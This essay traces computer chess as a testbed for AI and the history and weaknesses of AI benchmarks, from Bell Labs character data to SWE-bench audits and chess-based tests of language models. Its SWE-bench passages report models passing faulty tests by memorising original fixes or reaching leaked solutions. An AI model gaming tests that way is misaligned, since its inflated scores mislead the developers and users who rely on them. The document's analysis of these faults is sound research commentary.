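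Stockfish has won the Top Chess Engine Championship twelve seasons in a row. In the final of Season 29, which ended in April 2026, it beat a newcomer called Reckless 59–41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela had come third in the preceding league, as Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reports. Stockfish's neural network can't account for the whole run, because Stockfish won the first of those twelve titles in July 2020, a month before the network was added.

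Programmers replaced the old chess program's hand-written evaluation function with a learned one, kept the deep alpha–beta search, and produced the strongest chess program in the world. This favours Anicker's diagnosis over Ensmenger's. The program is still some way from Shannon's Type A, though, because it uses many rules of thumb to decide how deeply to search each line.

### Did chess get a second act?

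Ensmenger wrote that computer chess, unlike the fruit fly, had no second period of scientific use. Seven years later, Kasparov argued the opposite in the editorial *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, writing that "now the chess fruit fly is back under the microscope." *Science* published the editorial alongside the AlphaZero paper.

Kasparov agreed with much of Ensmenger's account of the past. Minimax and faster chips had been enough to beat him, which dismayed AI researchers who had expected the task to require deeper insight. In his view, AlphaZero was different because it produced its own knowledge of chess. It had learned the value of the pieces for itself, and it favored active pieces over extra material. He thought people could learn from this, although the program couldn't explain itself. He also admitted he was pleased that it played rather like him. That is a reason to want better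 evidence than his impressions of its style.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts inside AlphaZero's trained network, treating each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. They found candidates by comparing positions from move sequences that AlphaZero's search preferred with positions from sequences it rejected. They kept a concept only if they could use it to teach an earlier, weaker version of the network to choose better moves, and they filtered out concepts already reflected in human games.

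They then gave puzzles based on the remaining concepts to four top grandmasters, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. All four did better the second time. Four players are too few to separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice, but a similar experiment would have been of little use with Deep Blue, because its programmers had supplied its chess knowledge themselves.

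I would count this as a small second act. Researchers went back to chess with a new kind of program and used it to study what a network has learned and whether people can learn it too. But Silver and colleagues say that the program's algorithm was "originally devised for the game of Go", and chess served to show that it worked elsewhere.

### Outside the game board

Methods used in Go programs had begun to spread to other fields before AlphaGo. The 2016 paper credits Monte Carlo tree search with advances in planning, scheduling and constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions). It was less clear whether combining tree search with self-play would work as well outside games. In Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily, and Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms, noted that all these results came from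 settings that researchers could simulate perfectly. Games also have an unambiguous winner, whereas a self-driving car has to trade off speed, law and safety in a world that no simulator fully captures.

Mathematics is closer to a game. AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. As in AlphaZero, a network proposes the next steps, a tree search explores them, and the system learns from its successes. It trained on about 80 million formal statements, most of which a language model had translated from ordinary mathematical prose. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems but needed days of computing. Like the rules of chess for AlphaZero, the proof checker determined which moves were legal and whether the program had won.

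In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that they had tried Monte Carlo tree search on a language model's reasoning, inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but could not make it work at scale. A model writing text has vastly more possible continuations than a chess player has moves. When the researchers limited the options, the search tended to get stuck. They also found it very hard to train a value network to judge unfinished reasoning.

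Reinforcement learning without tree search worked much better. By rewarding mainly correct final answers, the team raised a model's score on an American mathematics contest from about 16% to over 70%. One team's failure with search doesn't prove that it can't help language models, but the two projects suggest that learning from checkable results carries over more easily than AlphaZero's tree search, which needs well-defined moves and a reliable way to judge unfinished lines. That kind of learning doesn't owe much to chess, since Arthur Samuel had used it in checkers in the 1950s and Gerald Tesauro in backgammon in the 1990s.

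AlphaZero's method also fails on some simple games. Bei Zhou and Søren Riis tested it on Nim, in which players take turns removing matchsticks from one of several heaps, and whoever cannot move loses. They found that learning stalled as they added heaps. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes the result as applying to a whole category of games and relates it to earlier discoveries of Go positions in which strong programs lose to near-beginners.

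Nim has a short, exact solution. A player writes the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and counts the 1s in each column. A player whose move leaves an even number in every column can always win. Heaps of 1, 3 and 5, for example, are 001, 011 and 101 in binary, and every column has an odd count. Cutting the heap of 5 to 2, or 010, makes all the counts even.

In Nim, removing a single matchstick can turn a won position into a lost one, so a network can learn little from positions that look alike. In chess and Go, similar positions more often have similar values. Ensmenger listed Nim among the games AI researchers might have chosen instead of chess, and his general point holds up well here, because researchers who test a method only on chess and Go will not find this weakness.

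### Why this doesn't rerun the 1970s

Go required methods that chess had not, and some of them proved useful elsewhere. But the researchers who developed them had resources that nobody had in the 1970s, so AlphaGo does not prove that AI researchers should have chosen Go from the start.

Hardware is the most obvious difference between later Go programs and those of the 1970s. The larger version of AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. Even Pachi, which had no deep network, ran 100,000 simulations a move. A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, so choosing one move could require playing out up to 15 million. No computer of the 1970s could have done that in tournament time. AlphaGo also used a network design from image recognition and training data from an online Go server.

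Go researchers also built on earlier work. They turned to random sampling after others had spent decades refining alpha–beta and finding out where it failed, and *Learning to Play* says that Go became AI's new test of game intelligence only after Deep Blue had won. If programmers had taken up Go in 1970, they might have discovered sampling thirty years earlier, but they might equally have spent a decade on programs that lost to beginners, with no rising Elo rating to show the people who paid for their computers.

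## What studies of benchmarks show

Ensmenger's account of chess is an example of a more general idea, that when a field measures its progress by a contest, researchers gradually shift towards whatever raises the score. AI's contests today are mostly benchmarks, which are shared tasks with a score for comparing systems. Social scientists have studied benchmarks through interviews, counts of papers and company announcements, so there is more evidence about them than about computer chess.

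### Where leaderboards came from

*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) begins its history around 1960 at Bell Labs, where W. H. Highleyman and L. A. Kamentsky had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits. They put the 1,800 characters on punch cards, and Highleyman later offered copies to anyone who would pay for reproduction and postage. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters, but it recognised 19.6% of those in the Bell Labs data. Bledsoe later trained his program on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten. This was probably the first time anyone had divided a dataset into training and test sets, which is now standard practice. Highleyman warned that the data made an incomplete and temporary standard, but other laboratories went on using them.

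In the 1980s DARPA, which had become wary of AI researchers' promises, began funding work on shared tasks with fixed data and a numerical score. A separate government body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran the tests. Researchers grumbled that it was like "being in first grade again", but some laboratories took part without DARPA funding. Orr and Kang's third episode is the Netflix Prize of 2006, which added a public leaderboard and a million-dollar prize.

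Their title echoes McCarthy's *AI as Sport*, but Orr and Kang cite neither McCarthy nor Ensmenger, and they leave chess out. They don't claim to give a complete history, so the omission doesn't prove that chess had no influence. Still, benchmark culture has well-documented origins in character and speech recognition. Tracing it to chess would require evidence of a link, such as a DARPA manager who took the idea from chess tournaments. Highleyman was offering copies of the data in 1963, four years before MacHack Six played in its first tournament. On this evidence, chess was a separate case of the same tendency.

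### A prize for the wrong thing

Netflix still rented out DVDs by post when it launched its competition. It offered the prize to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. Entrants received 100 million ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part.

In June 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached the target with a blend of 104 algorithms, combined by a neural network. Netflix never used the blend because its engineers decided that the extra accuracy didn't justify the work of running something so complicated. The business had also changed. Netflix had begun streaming in 2007 and could now see what people watched, when they paused and whether they finished, which was more informative than their star ratings.

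The measurement was sound. Netflix kept some of the test ratings private so that nobody could tailor an entry to them, and the winners did predict ratings 10% better. But the score didn't penalise complexity, so entrants had reason to add another algorithm whenever it helped slightly. Chess programmers who spent years on tiny gains in alpha–beta were responding to the same kind of incentive. This did Netflix little harm, since it could decline to use the result. Ensmenger's charge is more serious, because a field organised around a score can't discard the result so easily.

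### Did benchmarks narrow AI research?

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) provides the best evidence that this happened to AI as a whole. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government. They also searched 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 in 14 leading AI venues for keywords linked to five approaches. Papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, multiplied from 2013. Work on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so its share of a fast-growing field shrank. They call the outcome an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop.

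Their explanation is close to Ensmenger's account of minimax. If researchers need a record score to publish in the best places, their safest plan is to slightly improve the current leader. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was the path of least resistance because it guaranteed some improvement, unlike seeking an intellectual breakthrough. François Chollet, who created a widely used deep learning library, said of the field, "we're not doing science here. We're doing engineering." Schaeffer had said much the same about chess programs in 1991.

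Nobody has made such a count for chess in the 1970s, but even this one can't show that benchmarks caused the change. Researchers may have moved to deep learning because it worked. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet easily won a contest on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled images. AlexNet had nearly the same design as a network from 1989, but its creators had used graphics processors to train a far larger version, with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000. Koch and Peterson also think the technology companies mattered, because they had the data and the money to keep scaling up.

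In their history, however, the field stayed varied from the late 1980s until 2012, even though researchers competed on benchmarks. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks each had a period in fashion, and all were reasonably competitive while data and computers were still limited. The field narrowed only when extra hardware began to raise one method's scores more reliably than the others'. Minimax had the same advantage in chess. This suggests amending Ensmenger's argument to say that a contest may do little to narrow a field until someone finds a method that keeps improving with more computing power.

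Koch and Peterson also give benchmarks much of the credit for deep learning's rise. In their account, AI before the late 1980s was split into rival camps that could not settle their disputes, and researchers attracted money by publicising successes on "toy problems", including chess. Chess is an awkward example, since it already had tournaments and Elo ratings. DARPA's first speech recognition contest, in 1987, set a rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon against a statistical one from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", but after years of argument a crude score settled the question in its favour. It won narrowly in 1987 and decisively against a larger field the next year.

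Koch and Peterson go further, and argue that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because researchers let outsiders choose the problems and measure the results. Passing the Turing test, they write, required "a market for artificial customer service agents, not a theory of a mind". This counts against Ensmenger's view that the pursuit of performance leads a field away from what matters. Koch and Peterson agree with him that researchers gave up theory, and several of the people they interviewed said that deep learning has hardly any. But the methods that won on benchmarks went on to work in translation, medical imaging and protein structure prediction, while Deep Blue's methods had no such success. How much a field loses by chasing scores therefore depends largely on whether the winning method works on other problems.

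In *State-of-the-Art*, Campolo (2025) suggests reasons why researchers accept this arrangement, but offers no new data. AI researchers have always argued about theory, and a benchmark lets them set those arguments aside and work on improving a number. Campolo cites the linguist Mark Liberman, who noticed that researchers who had resented DARPA's tests were soon testing themselves as often as they could, and who compared the habit to gambling. Campolo also observes that benchmarks direct attention to the best current result and away from any distant goal. When scores approach the maximum, researchers write a harder test. Computer chess, by contrast, had a final goal, which was to beat the world champion, and IBM dismantled its machine after achieving it.

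Defenders of benchmarks accept many of the complaints. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians had taught that access to a test set should be restricted, because people who keep consulting it will end up fitting their models to it. Machine learning researchers published their test sets online, and the field still advanced. The article also grants that benchmarks favour large companies and perpetuate social biases, but it treats as undeniable that they have driven progress. The history above shows two clear benefits, since Highleyman's data exposed an inflated claim and a common score let each laboratory build on whatever had worked elsewhere.

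### What a score measures

Both benefits depend on construct validity, which is how far a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. It was detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, which were present in most of the positive images. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%.

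Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, reviewed about 110 studies published between 2014 and 2024. Besides weak construct validity, they found many reports of contamination, in which a model has already seen the test questions during training. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems added to a programming contest site before 5 September 2021, but none added later. The review is a useful catalogue of what can go wrong, but it can't show how common these faults are, because the researchers started from one well-known critique, followed the citations outwards and kept only papers mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks.

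Chess shows that a precise score can still lack construct validity. An Elo rating measures a program's strength at chess very well. Simon was wrong to expect that strength to reveal something about intellect in general, and more accurate ratings would not have corrected his mistake.

Companies now have considerable freedom to choose which scores the public sees. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned in the main announcements of 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in only one release. The most popular, a set of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

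The developers also disagreed about what the tests were for. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it did so. Other announcements put it under "reasoning" or, in one case, "cost-efficient intelligence". Criticism had little visible effect. In July 2025, a review found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it checked in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the year's mentions of that test came after the review.

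Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks increasingly serve as marketing. Their figures support that, but also make it less clear that a contest determines what a field works on. Chess programs all had to play the same game against the same rivals, whereas a company that does badly on one benchmark can advertise another. Earlier research had found more concentration. According to an interview on AIhub, about 12 institutions had created the datasets behind at least half of all dataset use in machine learning. The two findings concern different things. A company's announcement shows what it wants customers to notice, and its engineers may be working towards different tests.

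### How a benchmark wore out

SWE-bench Verified was for a time one of the most cited measures of how well AI can program. The model writes fixes for 500 reported problems in real software, and automatic tests check whether each fix works. When the benchmark was created, 93 professional developers screened its tasks for vague descriptions and faulty tests. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create it, stopped reporting scores on it. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), OpenAI considered the benchmark increasingly contaminated, and many of the tasks it audited had tests that rejected correct solutions.

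The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed, according to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026). It found faulty tests in 59.4% of them. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because failed tasks are the most likely to have faulty tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that this is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Some of the tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned.

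*Beyond Passing Tests* reports that the best score on the benchmark had reached 97% by September 2026. A model with that score fails only 15 tasks, so unless someone had repaired the tests, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks with known faults. It could have guessed what the tests required, since programmers often follow the same conventions, or memorized the original fix. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce either the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. The last few points on the leaderboard may therefore be a poor measure of programming skill.

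OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Another audit found that models could reach leaked solutions and scored substantially worse without them. Programming models nevertheless improved enormously while the benchmark was in use. Researchers could find its faults partly because the tasks were public, but public tasks also end up in training data, which limits how long such a benchmark is useful.

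### Why chess came back

Because fixed tests become less informative over time, some researchers have returned to games. In August 2025 Google launched Game Arena on Kaggle, its platform for machine learning competitions, with chess as the first game. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that it is hard to tell whether a model has solved a familiar problem or remembered the answer, and that a test no longer separates models once they score close to 100%. A game has a clear winner and becomes harder as the opponents improve. The launch included a knockout exhibition between eight models, but the rankings are based on more than a hundred matches between each pair of models.

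In 1950, Shannon gave some of the same reasons for choosing chess, but Game Arena tests language models built for general use. Google acknowledges that Stockfish or AlphaZero would beat any of them. Deep Blue's designers could devote all their effort to chess, down to the circuits on the chips, so a win proved only that they had built a good chess machine. If a general model plays well without special preparation, it must be using abilities or knowledge it acquired for other purposes, and these might be useful elsewhere.

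That possibility still needs evidence. Google compares planning and adapting in a game to the thinking that science and business require, which is a milder version of Simon's claim. Recent results give some reason for doubt. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) reports ratings for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from a ChessBench list dated 27 October 2026: 1745 Elo on the model's highest reasoning setting and 1531 on the next. If those ratings are comparable to human ones, Astra plays like a club player. Yet OpenAI credits the same model with new results about the gaps between prime numbers. Deep Blue, by contrast, beat the world champion but could do nothing except play chess. Evidently a system can be strong at either chess or research without being strong at the other.

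The ratings also show that computing power still matters. With a gap of 214 points, the model on its highest setting should score about 77% against itself on the lower one. Anyone who compares two general models at chess has to decide how long each may think, a problem McCarthy raised about chess programs in 1997.

In each of the 12 tasks in Pricope's own benchmark, a model must work out how a game could have reached a given chess position. Seven tasks require a complete legal game of an exact length, four require the only possible final moves, and one requires both possible last moves. Astra, on its second-highest setting, gave the right answer in 2 of 24 attempts without tools and 6 of 24 when it could run code.

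In one failed task, the model had to construct a game of 45 plies. It produced a legal game of 47 plies and an argument that no shorter game was possible because a pawn on g6 blocked a bishop's path. In the correct solution, the bishop passes through g6 before the pawn gets there. The argument relied on the order of moves in the model's own game, which other games need not follow.

Pricope chose ten of the 12 tasks after seeing how Astra performed, partly to keep ones it had failed, so the low scores are not a fair estimate of its ability at such puzzles. The sample is also small, and another copy of Astra helped with the grading. Pricope suspects that the model was trained on few worked explanations of these puzzles, since the archives often print only the solution, but has not tested this.

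Stockfish would be little help with these tasks, because it searches for good future moves and the tasks concern the game's past. But specialist programs can already reconstruct games from a final position, so someone could build a machine that did well on many of the tasks and nothing else. A developer could also train a general model on the puzzles, which Pricope has published with solutions and an automatic scoring system designed for reinforcement learning. Pricope recommends that future tests include newly composed problems.
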